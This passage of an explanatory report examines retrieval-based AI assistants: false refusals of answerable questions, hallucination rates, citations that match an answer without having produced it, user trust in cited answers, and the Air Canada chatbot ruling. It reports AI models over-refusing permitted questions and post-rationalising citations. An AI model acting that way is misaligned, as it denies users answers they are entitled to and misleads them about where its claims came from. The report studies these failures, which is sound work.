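Models that decline more often tend to make more false refusals, but a better model can reduce both false refusals and answers it should have declined to give, as the two Qwen models show. Even a modest rate of false refusal matters if most questions are answerable. Suppose a help desk receives 1,000 questions and the search finds sufficient passages for 900. At Qwen3-32B's rates, the system would wrongly decline about 105 of those and rightly decline about 51 of the other 100, so about two-thirds of its refusals would be false.

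Muhamed and colleagues found a more extreme case. They took questions that leading models could answer and edited the text. Some edits were slight enough that a competent model should still answer, while others made a refusal necessary. GPT-4o missed only 4.3% of the necessary refusals but declined more than 60% of the questions it should have answered. It would probably decline fewer answerable questions in ordinary use, because even the answerable questions in the test contained a deliberate flaw and the prompt gave the model a list of reasons to decline.

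Some false refusals occur because the search misses relevant passages. In February 2026, users of NotebookLM reported in *Critical Regression*, a thread on a Google forum, that the product was saying material in their files did not exist. One had uploaded a book titled "Selected Essays by Fukuzawa Yukichi" and was told that the sources mentioned nobody named Fukuzawa. When the user selected only that file, the product answered correctly, which suggests that the search had missed the right passages when it covered other files too. A reply in the thread announced a fix, and two users confirmed that it worked. In August, another user reported similar failures in *NotebookLM Bug* (2026). These are individual complaints and do not show how common the problem was.

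If the search misses the page with the answer, the model is right to decline given the passages it received, but the reply "The sources do not say" is still false. "I did not find this in the passages I searched" would be accurate and would give the user a reason to try different words. Google lists other reasons NotebookLM may not answer a question, including unclear wording and sensitive language in a source that triggers a safety filter. A user who gets no answer therefore cannot assume that the files lack one.

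### Guessing without documents

The best-known current figures on guessing come from AA-Omniscience, a test by the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis. The original version had 6,000 factual questions on 42 topics (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025). The test supplies no documents, so it measures what a model does when it hasn't learned the answer in training. It does not directly measure systems restricted to specified sources.

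The firm's "hallucination rate" is the share of questions a model answered wrongly, out of all those it did not answer correctly:

hallucination rate = wrong answers / (wrong answers + partial answers + refusals)

On the results page for Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026), as of December 2026, Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon have the lowest rates, at 4% on certain settings. On those settings, out of every 100 questions they fail to answer correctly, they give a wrong answer to about 4 and decline or only partly answer the other 96.

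Models that know more do not necessarily guess less. Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest accuracy, 79%, and a net score (the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones) of 67. It therefore answered about 12% of the questions wrongly, which is more than half of the 21% it did not get right. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, has a hallucination rate of only 8%.

The net score sets c, the penalty for each wrong answer, at 1, which favours models that answer whenever they are more than 50% sure. On this measure, Claude Fable 5.2 scores 67, and a hypothetical model that got 50% right and 2% wrong would score 48. With c at 4, Claude Fable 5.2 would score about 31 and the hypothetical model would score 42. A hospital and a trivia app could therefore reasonably choose different models from the same results.

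A low rate on this test does not show that a model will decline when a handbook lacks the answer. Gemini 1.5 Pro declined every question in one of Joren and colleagues' tests when it had no passages, but gave wrong answers in 40.4% of the human-labelled cases with insufficient passages.

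## Do citations show where an answer came from?

A citation can lead to a passage that supports an answer even when the model would have given the same answer without that passage. Suppose a model has learned in training that many employers offer 16 weeks of parental leave. When an employee asks about leave, the model writes "16 weeks" based on its training, then cites the handbook because the figures match. The employee finds the same figure in the handbook and cannot tell that the model didn't use the handbook to produce the answer. The difference appears only if the company changes its policy, say to 18 weeks, and the model still answers "16 weeks".

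| Where the model got "16 weeks" | Reply while the handbook gives 16 weeks | Reply after the handbook changes to 18 weeks |
|---|---|---|
| The handbook | "16 weeks", citing the handbook | "18 weeks", citing the handbook |
| Its training | "16 weeks", citing the handbook | "16 weeks", citing the handbook |

Before the change, both citations are correct because the page supports the statement, but only the citation from the model that used the handbook is also faithful. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, by Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, defines a citation as faithful if the system retrieved the passage, and the passage supports the statement and had a causal effect on it. The paper calls producing an answer from training and then finding a passage to fit it post-rationalisation.

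A passage can also influence a statement without supporting it. If a handbook grants full pay for the first four weeks and a model misreads this as 16 weeks on full pay, the page caused the mistake but doesn't support it. *ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) therefore separates contributive attribution, which finds the sources that caused a statement, from corroborative attribution, which finds sources that support it. Some citations can do neither because the cited page never existed. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch, 2026) estimated that 3% to 13% of the web links that ten commercial systems cited had probably never existed, though those systems searched the open web rather than a specified set of sources.

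### Planting words in another passage

Wallat and colleagues ran the best-known test of citation faithfulness in 2024. They used Command R+, a model Cohere had trained to answer with citations, and gave it real users' questions with five Wikipedia passages each. They took a short phrase the model had cited, such as "Emperor penguin", added it to the end of a different passage, and asked the question again. A bare phrase is a poor reason to cite a passage, so they treated a citation to the altered passage as a sign of post-rationalisation.

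Command R+ cited the altered passage in 12% of cases when the passage came from a random document, in 57% when the model had identified the passage as relevant but not cited it, and in 55% when the model had already cited the passage for something else.

The paper's abstract describes the result as "up to 57% of the citations", but that figure comes from a test designed to provoke the behaviour, so it does not estimate how many ordinary citations are unfaithful. It also appears to leave out the roughly one-third of cases in which the phrase did not reappear in the new answer. Counting those would lower the figure to between 36% and 40%. The study covered one model and one set of questions.

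*Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations* (Khan and Bhuyan, 2026) repeated the test on a much smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B. In one case, the model correctly answered that Heath Ledger plays the Joker in a Batman film and cited the article about Ledger. Khan and Bhuyan then added "Heath Ledger plays the" to the plot summary of a Batman cartoon. The model gave the same answer but cited the plot summary, even though the Ledger article was still in the prompt.

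When words were planted in passages that the model had retrieved but not cited, its citation moved to those passages in 14.0%, 9.1% and 14.8% of cases on three sets of Wikipedia questions, and in 2.9% on a set that used other web pages. The planted words caused these moves, since the model had not cited those passages for the same claims before. For passages the model had already cited for something else, counting any citation gave 79% to 90%, but all of these passages had citations before the words were planted. Counting only citations for the planted claim gave 11% to 20%. The 55% for Command R+ may have the same problem, depending on how Wallat and colleagues matched citations to claims.

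Khan and Bhuyan acknowledge that once the words are in the cartoon summary, a model that cites it could simply be following the instruction to answer from the passages. The test also cannot show that the answer came from training, because the model may have learned Ledger's name from the right article and then chosen the citation by matching words. In either case, the citation does not reliably show where the answer came from.

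Training a model to give correct answers does not seem to fix this. Khan and Bhuyan tested three search agents that other developers had trained from the same Qwen model by rewarding correct answers. Two showed no detectable change in how often their citations moved, and the third did slightly worse on one question set. The test could have missed a change of less than about seven percentage points.

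### Changing what the passage says

A more direct test is to edit the fact in the passages and ask again, as RAG-Stress does. In *Cited but Unused*, Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) took a value from the model's answer, usually a year, and changed it throughout the passages. If the model repeated the original value, they counted the claim as coming from training. For example, after they changed the founding date of the Seljuk Empire to 1866, a model still answered 1037 and cited two of the edited passages.

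| Model | Claims that kept the original value | Of those, claims with a citation |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 1.2% (6 of 498) | 1 of 6 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 6.5% (27 of 417) | 12 of 27 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 8.3% (38 of 456) | 36 of 38 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 8.2% (35 of 426) | 35 of 35 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 13.3% (56 of 420) | 50 of 56 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 15.7% (70 of 446) | 66 of 70 |

The four larger models cited sources for recalled claims about as often as for claims taken from the passages, so readers cannot tell the two apart by whether a claim has a citation.

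The rates depend heavily on how the passages are edited. In an early version, the researchers forgot to change the passages' titles, so a model could still read the true year there. Fixing this cut the rate for Qwen2.5-7B from 18.7% to 8.2%. Moving a date by two to five years lowered it further, to 4.6%, while moving it by more than a century raised it to 16.3%. The test therefore partly measures whether a model is sensibly rejecting an absurd date. In about a quarter of cases, Qwen2.5-14B reported the edited value, gave the one it had learned, and warned that the source looked wrong, which is a good way for a restricted system to handle the conflict.

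A model can follow the passage even when it can answer correctly without it. Qwen2.5-7B could state 220 of the tested values with no passages, but it still switched to the edited value for 191 of them. Similarly, a model that gives leave as 16 weeks without the handbook would probably switch to 18 if the handbook were changed to 18.

Nobody appears to have published a citation faithfulness test of the leading commercial models of 2026. The nearest evidence comes from Jeripity Venkata, whose experiments with false sentences did not involve citations. Claude followed the false sentence 94.2% of the time, Gemini 97.1% and GPT-5.5 98.2%, even when the prompt told the models that they had previously given a different answer. A strict instruction can also keep a model from using its training. *In RAG We Trust?* (2026) gave a model three off-topic passages and an instruction to answer only from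 them. The model declined to answer any of the 147 questions, although it had answered 83.7% correctly without passages. However, off-topic passages are easy to recognise, and a model has no reason to decline when a passage agrees with its training.

A support checker, which compares a statement with its source, cannot detect a correct but unfaithful citation, because the statement and source agree. The edits by Abbas and colleagues made the passages contradict the recalled claims, so a checker could have detected the mismatch. Their main checker still rated a recalled claim as less supported than a claim from the passages only 51% of the time on average, where guessing would give 50%. A weak checker seems the most likely explanation. Abbas and colleagues instead attribute the result to models choosing citations that agree with their answers, but the edits had removed the recalled value from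 every passage.

### Removing passages one set at a time

ContextCite, the method of Cohen-Wang and colleagues, estimates how much each sentence or passage contributed to a statement. It removes random sets of them from the prompt and recalculates the probability that the model would write the same statement. With vᵢ equal to 1 if source i stays and 0 if it goes, and p for that probability, the method fits

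log(p / (1 − p)) ≈ b + w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + w_d v_d

The weight wᵢ is the influence score of source i. Most statements depend on only a few sources, so the fit works with few runs. One example needed 32 runs for a text of 98 sentences.

An invented example shows where removal works and fails. The model has written "16 weeks", and the table gives the probability that it would write that again.

| What else could supply the figure | With the handbook page | Without it |
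|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 95% | 3% |
| A staff FAQ among the passages | 95% | 94% |
| The model's training | 95% | 90% |

If the FAQ repeats the figure, removing only the handbook page makes that page look unimportant. Removing documents at random helps because about a quarter of the runs omit both, which sharply lowers the answer's probability, so the fitted weights attribute the answer partly to each. But removing documents doesn't remove what the model learned in training, so a low score can mean either that the passage is irrelevant or that the model had already learned its content.

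Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026), in *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*, tested this by training three open models on a collection of cybersecurity documents. They mixed passages from that collection with passages the models had not been trained on, and adapted four scoring methods, including ContextCite, to tell the two kinds apart. The best result was 52% correct, compared with 50% expected from guessing. The test is demanding because a model can use a passage in the prompt even if it has already learned the content. Removal works better when nothing else could have caused the output. When Cohen-Wang and colleagues hid malicious instructions in a document and the model followed them, ContextCite ranked those instructions as the strongest influence more than 95% of the time.

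### Tracing how a model decides to cite

van Dort and Heuss (2026), in *How Do LLMs Cite?*, looked inside Llama-3.1-8B as it decided whether to add a citation. They asked simple questions such as "What is the capital of Uganda?" twice, once with a document that gave the answer and once with an unrelated one. The model could answer "Kampala" both times but should cite only the first document. They then copied internal values from one run into the other, one component at a time, and measured how far this moved the model towards opening a citation bracket instead of ending the sentence.

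Many components contributed, and the process relied heavily on matching names. An early layer processed "Uganda" in the document, and the model carried this information to "Uganda" in the question. Copying the internal values at that second "Uganda" was enough to restore or break the citation, even though the question was worded the same in both runs. The values at the answer, "Kampala", mattered less than van Dort and Heuss had expected for a faithful citation, and they suggest that a process running alongside the one that produces the answer may determine whether the model cites.

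Amplifying these components by 20% restored more than 90% of missing citations, and weakening a stricter selection of them removed 9 of 13 unwarranted citations. This is good evidence that the components control citing. The evidence that citing is separate from answering is weaker, because van Dort and Heuss did not trace how the model produced its answers. They studied one small model with one document at a time. Their unrelated documents were about other subjects, so the experiment does not show how often the model would cite a page that mentions Uganda but not its capital.

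### Citing while writing and citing afterwards

Some models write each citation along with the sentence it belongs to, while other systems finish the answer and then search for passages that match it. Wallat and colleagues call citations added afterwards unfaithful "by design", because they cannot reflect how the model arrived at its answer. The answer may still have come from the cited passage, but the citation is no evidence of this. Citations written along with the answer can also be unfaithful. Command R+ drafted a complete answer without citations before writing the cited version, which may have contributed to its high rates of unfaithful citations.

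*Generation-Time vs. Post-hoc Citation* (Saxena, Padia and colleagues, 2025) compared the two approaches, mostly using Llama-3.1-8B. In its main results, correctness combines citation precision and recall, and coverage is the share of expected citations that appear in the answer.

| Task | Correctness: while writing / afterwards | Coverage: while writing / afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| General questions (ALCE) | 21% / 42% | 37% / 75% |
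| Questions on long documents (LongBench-Cite) | 12% / 12% | 65% / 78% |
| Scientific papers (REASONS) | 27% / 26% | 97% / 99% |
| Checking claims (FEVER) | 94% / 75% | 27% / 74% |

Adding citations after writing the answer covered more of the expected sources on every task, but citing while writing was more accurate on FEVER. The measures are hard to interpret because the paper defines coverage almost exactly as it defines recall. A recall of 27% would limit correctness to 43%, but the paper reports 94%. In a separate check, two annotators found every claim supported in 78% of the outputs with citations added afterwards and 69% of those with citations added during writing.

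The better approach seems to depend on the model. *AGRaME* (2024) found that adding citations afterwards improved them for two small models. *On the Capacity of Citation Generation by Large Language Models* (2024) found the reverse for models that already cited well, although its later step used only a simple measure of text similarity. In *MegaMem* (2026), a later step also cut the average number of listed documents from 5.00 to 2.31 without affecting answer quality. None of these comparisons measured faithfulness.

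### Why faithfulness matters

Citation correctness is enough for an employee who opens the handbook and finds "16 weeks". The policy is the same whether the model took the figure from the handbook or from its training data, and people often write down something they know and look up a reference afterwards. A faithful citation can still accompany a wrong answer if the source is bad, as when a model takes "12 weeks" from the old memo and cites it.

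Faithfulness matters most when sources change. If the government raised the £35,000 income limit for the winter fuel payment, a chatbot that had been giving the old limit from its training would keep giving it. A check of its citations last year would have found nothing wrong, because the source and the answer still matched. Qwen2.5-7B kept the original value in 4.6% of cases when the edit was small, as most real updates are. At that rate, 1,000 answers about changed figures would include 46 outdated ones. The rate for a current system could be much lower, and private policies carry less risk than public figures because a model is less likely to have learned them.

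The unfaithful citation also becomes incorrect once the source changes, so a reader who opens the page will catch the error. The danger is to readers who don't open it, and to operators who assume that a system with correct citations will follow the next update. Wallat and colleagues add that in law and medicine, readers may struggle to judge whether a complex document supports a statement. Evidence that the model used the document would then help somewhat, though a model can also misread a document it uses.

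An operator can test for this without access to the model's internals by changing 16 weeks to 18 in a copy of the handbook and asking the question again. The new figure should be plausible, and it has to replace the old one everywhere, including in titles and in other documents such as the FAQ. Otherwise an answer of "16 weeks" may come from a place the operator missed.

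## How do citations and an official name affect trust?

People rate AI answers slightly higher when the answers have citations, even though few people open the sources. Researchers distinguish trust, an attitude that people report, from reliance, which is whether they act on an answer. For example, an employee may call an assistant that answers questions about leave trustworthy but still phone the personnel department before booking time off. Higher ratings therefore don't show that citations cause overreliance, which means accepting a wrong answer.

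### Trust ratings with zero, one or five citations

In March 2024, Ding, Facciani and colleagues asked 303 people recruited online to each type ten questions of their own into a website, read short answers from GPT-4, and rate their trust in each answer from 1 to 10 (*Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, 2025). They randomly assigned each person to see zero, one or five citations.

The website found relevant citations by sending GPT-4's finished answer to Google and attaching the top results. The cited pages therefore did not influence the answer and did not necessarily support it. Some participants instead saw random citations from other people's questions. Each citation appeared as a number, and hovering over it showed the page's web address.

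Participants' average trust rating was 7.73 for answers without citations, 8.10 with one citation and 8.17 with five. The difference between one and five could easily be due to chance. Having any citation had a small effect, about a sixth of the standard deviation of the ratings. Participants also rated answers to factual questions higher than other answers, by about 0.37 points, so question type mattered about as much as citations.

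The paper's abstract states that trust rose even when the citations were random, but the figures give this only weak support. After adjusting for participants' age, education and other characteristics, relevant citations raised trust by 0.394 points. Random citations scored 0.268 points lower than relevant ones, which leaves

0.394 − 0.268 = 0.126 points

as the effect of random citations compared with none. Given the size of the groups, the margin of error is roughly 0.2 points either way, so random citations may have had no effect. The real margin is probably wider, because the analysis treats ten ratings from one person as if they came from ten people.

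Li and Aral (2025) provide stronger evidence, from a preregistered experiment on a representative US sample, that links can raise trust in AI search answers even when the links are wrong. Showing how confident the system was reduced trust, whether that confidence was high or low.

Higher trust is a problem only if people place it in wrong answers. Ding and colleagues did not compare trust in right answers with trust in wrong ones, and their participants made no decisions based on what they read. If GPT-4 answered most of the questions correctly, much of the extra trust was justified.

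### Agreement with right and wrong answers

*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) measured reliance directly. In August 2024, 308 American adults each answered eight factual questions with help from a fictional AI system called Theta. One question was whether more than two-thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil. Theta answered four of the questions incorrectly, and participants did not find out which.

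Theta's reply could include an explanation, three links, both or neither. Participants could open the links but were asked not to search the web. Every question had two possible answers, and the table shows how often participants chose the same one as Theta.

| Theta's reply | Agreement when Theta was right | Agreement when Theta was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Answer and explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
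| Answer and sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Answer, explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% |

Participants agreed with bare answers more often when the answers were wrong than when they were right. This is because the researchers kept only questions that fewer than half of the people in a pilot test had answered correctly, so the wrong answer often seemed more plausible. Adding sources to a bare answer cut agreement with wrong answers by 10 points and raised agreement with right ones by 6. Adding an explanation raised agreement with wrong answers by 5 points and with right ones by 11.

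Many restricted systems give an explanation and sources together, as GOV.UK Chat does. When participants saw both, they accepted 76.9% of the wrong answers, almost as many as when they saw only the answer. The sources roughly offset the extra overreliance that the explanation caused.

Leaving out the explanation would not always help, because people also need to accept right answers. Let a be the share of questions on which the system is right, and suppose agreement stays as in the table. The percentage of questions that users get right is then

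sources only: 73.4a + 31.8(1 − a)

explanation and sources: 79.9a + 23.1(1 − a)

Users do better with sources alone when a is below about 57%, and better with both when it is above that. If the system is right 90% of the time, they get 69% right with sources alone and 74% with both. People would probably agree more often with a system they knew to be that accurate, so these figures only illustrate the trade-off.

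### Higher ratings with less reliance

Kim and colleagues also asked participants to rate Theta's replies. These ratings help explain why citations can raise trust in one study and reduce overreliance in another. The table covers wrong answers given without an explanation.

| Measure | No sources | With sources |
|---|---|---|
| How well the reply justifies its answer (1 to 7) | 2.81 | 3.90 |
| Participant's confidence in their own final answer (1 to 7) | 4.92 | 5.43 |
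| Agreement with the wrong answer | 78.2% | 68.2% |

Participants rated wrong answers as better justified when they came with sources, but accepted fewer of them. The ratings alone would suggest that sources make wrong answers more convincing. The rise in participants' confidence is harder to interpret, because someone who rejected Theta's answer after reading a source had good reason to feel confident.

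Satisfaction can mislead in the same way. In *Effects of LLM-based Search on Decision Making*, people were more satisfied with an AI search tool than with ordinary search, but relied on it too much when it was wrong. Colour-coded highlighting helped them notice errors and make better decisions. This is compatible with Li and Aral's finding that marking uncertainty lowers trust, because people may trust a tool less and still use it better.

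The quality of the sources also matters. Theta's links led to real pages that were mostly accurate, so a reader who opened one could discover that Theta was wrong. Forty-five participants commented that they had rejected Theta's answer when it conflicted with the sources. In the study by Ding and colleagues, hovering over a citation showed only a web address.

A source can also confirm a wrong answer, as the old memo does for "12 weeks", so the reduction in overreliance that Kim and colleagues measured does not apply to errors that come from an outdated document. The reduction may also be smaller when the source is long and technical, such as a court opinion.

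### Who opens the sources?

In the Theta experiment, 189 of the 308 participants never opened a source. Another 45 opened at least one every time they had the chance. The table shows how often participants chose the right answer, averaged over replies with and without explanations.

| Sources | Participant right when Theta was right | Participant right when Theta was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| None shown | 72.7% | 19.5% |
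| Shown, but none opened | 74.8% | 24.2% |
| Shown, and at least one opened | 81.7% | 37.0% |

When Theta was wrong, showing sources raised participants' accuracy from 19.5% to 27.4% overall. Participants opened a source in a quarter of these cases, and their accuracy was then 37.0%. This accounts for 4.4 of the 7.9 points (0.25 × (37.0 − 19.5)). The other 3.5 points came from cases in which participants opened no source. Seeing that there were sources may have made some participants more careful, or they may have noticed something in the web addresses.

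This split is only approximate because participants decided for themselves whether to open a source. Those who did may have been more careful or known more about the subject, and might have done better anyway. Even they accepted 63% of the wrong answers.

The same caution applies to a finding by Ding and colleagues. Participants checked a citation, by hovering over it, for 193 of the 1,976 answers that had one (9.8%), and they gave those answers lower trust ratings. The abstract describes this as a decrease in trust when participants checked, but the theory behind the study predicts that people check because they already have doubts.

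An invented example shows how doubt alone could produce this result. Suppose readers doubt 20 of 100 answers and rate them 6, and rate the other 80 answers 8.5. They check 10 of the answers they doubt, and checking doesn't change their ratings. The checked answers then average 6.0 and the unchecked ones 8.2.

Other results from the study do not show that checking reduces trust either. Trust averaged 7.55 for answers whose random citations people had checked and 7.73 for answers with no citations, a difference that could be due to chance. Participants who had hovered over a random citation did not trust the next few answers less. To measure the effect of checking, researchers would have to choose at random who opens the source.

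People may also check more when somebody is watching. Before the main experiment, Kim and colleagues observed 16 people over video calls as they used ChatGPT, and asked them to think aloud. They checked the sources in 64% of cases where ChatGPT supplied any, compared with 26% in the online experiment. Many had asked ChatGPT for sources, so the two rates are not directly comparable.

### Explanations that persuade

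Explanations seem to satisfy people's curiosity. In the Theta experiment, when a correct answer had no sources, 71% of participants wanted to ask a follow-up question if it also had no explanation, but only 28% did if it had one. The figures were almost the same for wrong answers.

Three of the twelve wrong explanations contradicted themselves. One stated that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but gave Brazil's population as 213 million and the continent's as 430 million, which is about half. Participants accepted 69.7% of the wrong answers with contradictory explanations and 83.3% of those with consistent ones, so they evidently noticed some of the contradictions. Because only three explanations were contradictory, the comparison also depends on which questions they concerned.

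In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (May 2026) tested explanations on people who were unlikely to be able to check the answers. The participants had finished high school, and the questions came from a very difficult engineering entrance exam. Each person judged eight AI answers, half of them wrong, and earned 25 cents for each correct judgment.

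The researchers divided participants into five groups of 25. One group saw only the answers. Each of the other four also saw either an argument for the answer, arguments for and against it, the model's reasoning trace (the text it generates before answering), or a summary of that trace.

| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Share of accepted answers that were wrong |
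|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 47.3% |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 43.9% |
| Reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 41.9% |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 43.6% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 40.9% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that reasoning traces and one-sided arguments persuade people without informing them. Their figures only partly support this. The one-sided argument raised acceptance of right answers by 14 points and of wrong answers by only 4. The trace raised acceptance of right answers by 15 points and left acceptance of wrong ones unchanged, so it seems to have given participants some useful information. The group that saw no explanation had the highest share of wrong answers among those it accepted.

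The study is also small. Each group made about 100 judgments of wrong answers, so the difference between two groups has a margin of error of about 14 points. All the differences in the middle column of percentages are smaller than that. Arguments for and against the answer gave the best result on wrong answers, but the advantage could be due to chance.

The participants' ratings of the explanations better support the idea that a convincing explanation can mislead. When people rated a reasoning trace as helpful, they accepted 86.7% of the answers and judged 55.8% correctly. When they rated it as unhelpful, they accepted 35.6% and judged 66.7% correctly. They gave the one-sided arguments the best ratings for helping them understand how the AI had reached its answer, although a different model had written those arguments after the answer was finished.

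A restricted system's answer can persuade in a similar way if the reader does not open the sources. For example, the answer "16 weeks on full pay, because the company tops up the statutory payment" gives a reason for the claim about pay, but the handbook supports neither the claim nor the reason.

### What an organisation's name adds

Nobody appears to have measured how much an organisation's name adds to people's trust in an AI answer. Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026), in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, reviewed research on how people respond to AI errors. They found few direct studies of systems that people reasonably take to be providing information on an organisation's behalf, such as an airline's chatbot or an employer's help desk assistant. They also describe the effect of a branded interface as understudied.

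The review distinguishes between scepticism, verification and reliance, which studies often treat as the same. A person is sceptical if they recognise that an answer may need checking. They verify it if they compare it with another source, though this may not reveal any error. The leave assistant's outdated reply, "12 weeks", shows how one can occur without another.

| What the employee does | Sceptical? | Verifies? | Relies on the answer? |
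|---|---|---|---|
| Plans 12 weeks of leave | No | No | Yes |
| Suspects the figure is old, but plans 12 weeks anyway | Yes | No | Yes |
| Opens the cited memo and finds "12 weeks" | Yes | Yes, but misses the error | Yes |
| Opens the handbook and finds "16 weeks" | Yes | Yes, and finds the error | No |
| Distrusts all chatbots and ignores the reply | Yes | No | No |

A study that records only reliance would not distinguish the first three employees, though they need different help. The first needs a reason to doubt the answer, the second an easier way to check it, and the third a source set without the memo. All 18 studies in the review's table examine reliance, but only six examine verification and only two examine scepticism.

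Blanchard and colleagues describe two reasons people may become sceptical. Something in the answer may seem wrong, such as a contradiction or a conflict with what they already know. Or they may know that a type of content, such as figures or medical advice, is risky or often wrong. The first reason has some experimental support, including the results on contradictory explanations. The second is plausible but untested, because no study in the review compared types of content.

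People seem more likely to verify an answer when checking takes little effort, which may be why sources reduced overreliance in the Theta experiment. General warnings have had weaker effects. In one experiment covered by the review, the notice "ChatGPT can make mistakes" did not detectably change whether medical students followed its diagnostic advice. In another, an intervention made people more sceptical of AI in general but did not significantly reduce the influence of specific false statements. A warning that an official chatbot can hallucinate may therefore do little to stop users from accepting a particular wrong answer.

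An official name probably increases trust in a chatbot, and some of that trust would be deserved. Editors have usually reviewed the pages on a government website, and a chatbot restricted to those pages is probably more accurate on government rules than one that searches the open web. But the editors haven't reviewed the sentences the chatbot generates. New York's MyCity chatbot was presented as a source of "trusted information" from city web pages, but it wrongly told employers they could take their workers' tips.

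Blanchard and colleagues argue that when an organisation promotes its tool as reliable, it encourages people to treat the answers as already checked. They also cite research showing that people who know less about AI are more receptive to it, so the people least able to notice errors may also be the least likely to look for them.

Whether an official name does harm depends on how it changes both accuracy and checking. Suppose a general chatbot gives 200 wrong answers in 1,000, and its users catch 40% of them, leaving 120 undetected. An official chatbot gives 100 wrong answers in 1,000, but its users catch only 10% because they trust the name. That leaves 90 undetected, so the official chatbot is safer. If it gave 150 wrong answers, 135 would go undetected, and users would be better off with the general chatbot even though it is less accurate.

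Researchers could test the effect of an official name by showing people identical answers, some right and some wrong, with and without a hospital's or a government's logo. If the logo made people accept right and wrong answers more often by the same amount, it would be persuading them without helping them tell the two apart. The experiment would also need to record whether participants opened the sources, since a name could make people check less without changing how trustworthy they rate an answer.

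### Moffatt v. Air Canada

Jake Moffatt relied on the chatbot on Air Canada's website in November 2022, after a grandmother died, according to the British Columbia Civil Resolution Tribunal's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024). The chatbot suggested that customers could apply for the reduced bereavement fare after travelling, and linked to the airline's page on bereavement travel, according to DWW's *BC Tribunal Finds Air Canada Liable for Inaccurate Advice*.

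The linked page contradicted the chatbot, stating that Air Canada did not accept applications after travel. Moffatt paid the full fare and applied for a partial refund, which Air Canada refused. The airline admitted that the chatbot's information was "misleading", according to the law firm Pinsent Masons, but argued that the link had given Moffatt the correct information.

The chatbot's technology is unknown. It may have been an older program with scripted replies, since the conversation took place shortly before ChatGPT's release. The case therefore doesn't show how often language models make such mistakes, although the reply has the same fault as a misgrounded answer.

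The tribunal held Air Canada liable for negligent misrepresentation. It found that the airline "did not take reasonable care to ensure its chatbot was accurate" and awarded Moffatt $650.88 in damages, according to CTV News' *Air Canada's chatbot gave a B.C. man the wrong information*. It also rejected what it understood to be the airline's argument that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal held the airline responsible for the information on its website, including the chatbot's replies, even though the correct rule appeared elsewhere on the site.

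## Can software find and repair unsupported statements?

A support checker can find most unsupported statements, but it also flags many that the sources do support. If a system rarely makes unsupported statements, more than half of a good checker's flags may be wrong. Software can delete or rewrite the flagged statements, but this usually loses some sound content too.

### How a checker works in a live system

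Suppose the leave assistant has drafted the reply "You get 16 weeks of parental leave on full pay." Before the employee receives it, a checker can do the following:

1. Split the draft into claims, here that the leave lasts 16 weeks and that it is on full pay.
2. Find the text in the retrieved passages that best matches each claim.
3. Score how well that text supports the claim.
4. Act on any claim whose score is below a threshold.

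Mulakkayala, van Stein and Plaat (2026), in *Detecting and Repairing Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, describe a system that asks a language model whether the source supports a claim, then compares the probabilities of the two possible replies:

P(support) = P("Yes") / (P("Yes") + P("No"))

If the model gives "Yes" a probability of 0.06 and "No" 0.54, the score is 0.10. This is below the 0.50 threshold, so the system would act on the claim. The score is not calibrated, so 0.10 does not mean that one in ten claims with that score is supported.

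An operator can choose what happens next.

| Action | What the employee receives | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Flag | The draft, with "on full pay" marked | The employee has to look up the pay |
| Delete | "You get 16 weeks of parental leave." | Nothing shows that the pay is unknown |
| Replace | The handbook's own sentence about leave | It may not fit the rest of the reply |
| Rewrite | "You get 16 weeks. The handbook does not specify the pay." | The model may make a new mistake |
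| Refuse | "I cannot answer that." | The employee loses the correct figure too |

### RAGTruth

Much of the research on checkers uses RAGTruth, a collection of 17,790 AI answers in which people marked the unsupported words. Niu, Wu and colleagues (2024) built it by giving six models, all now old, the same 2,965 tasks. The models used web passages to answer questions, summarised news and described businesses from structured data. The two people who marked each answer agreed 91.8% of the time on whether it contained a hallucination, but only 78.8% of the time on the exact words.

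In one example, a passage recommended 3D ultrasounds between 20 and 32 weeks of pregnancy and said the best pictures come between 24 and 30 weeks. The model gave 20 to 32 weeks "for the best pictures", which the annotators marked as a conflict with the passage. They also marked details that were missing from the source but might be true.

Researchers score a checker with three measures:

precision = bad answers flagged / all answers flagged

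recall = bad answers flagged / all bad answers

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Mulakkayala and colleagues trained a detector on RAGTruth and tested it on 2,700 answers, 943 of which had at least one marked hallucination. It flagged 916 answers, 740 of them correctly, which gives a precision of 80.8%, a recall of 78.5% and an F1 of 79.6%. This was the best result from five training runs.

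A program that flagged all 2,700 answers as containing unsupported statements would have a precision of 35%, a recall of 100% and an F1 score of 52%. Compared with that baseline, the 63.4% that Niu and colleagues got by prompting GPT-4 Turbo is modest. It caught 97.9% of the answers with unsupported statements, but fewer than half of the answers it flagged contained any. Finding the exact unsupported words is harder than flagging whole answers, and their own trained detector had an F1 of 52.7% on the first task and 78.7% on the second.

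Later rechecks showed that the labels also have gaps. The recheck by Yu and colleagues added 3,540 labelled stretches of text, and the largest groups were unsupported generalisations (39%) and errors of number or logic (25%). In one case, an illness had affected 100 people (95 passengers and 5 crew), but the answer gave "100 passengers and 5 crew". A checker that caught this mistake would have scored lower on precision under the original labels.

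### Four ways to judge support

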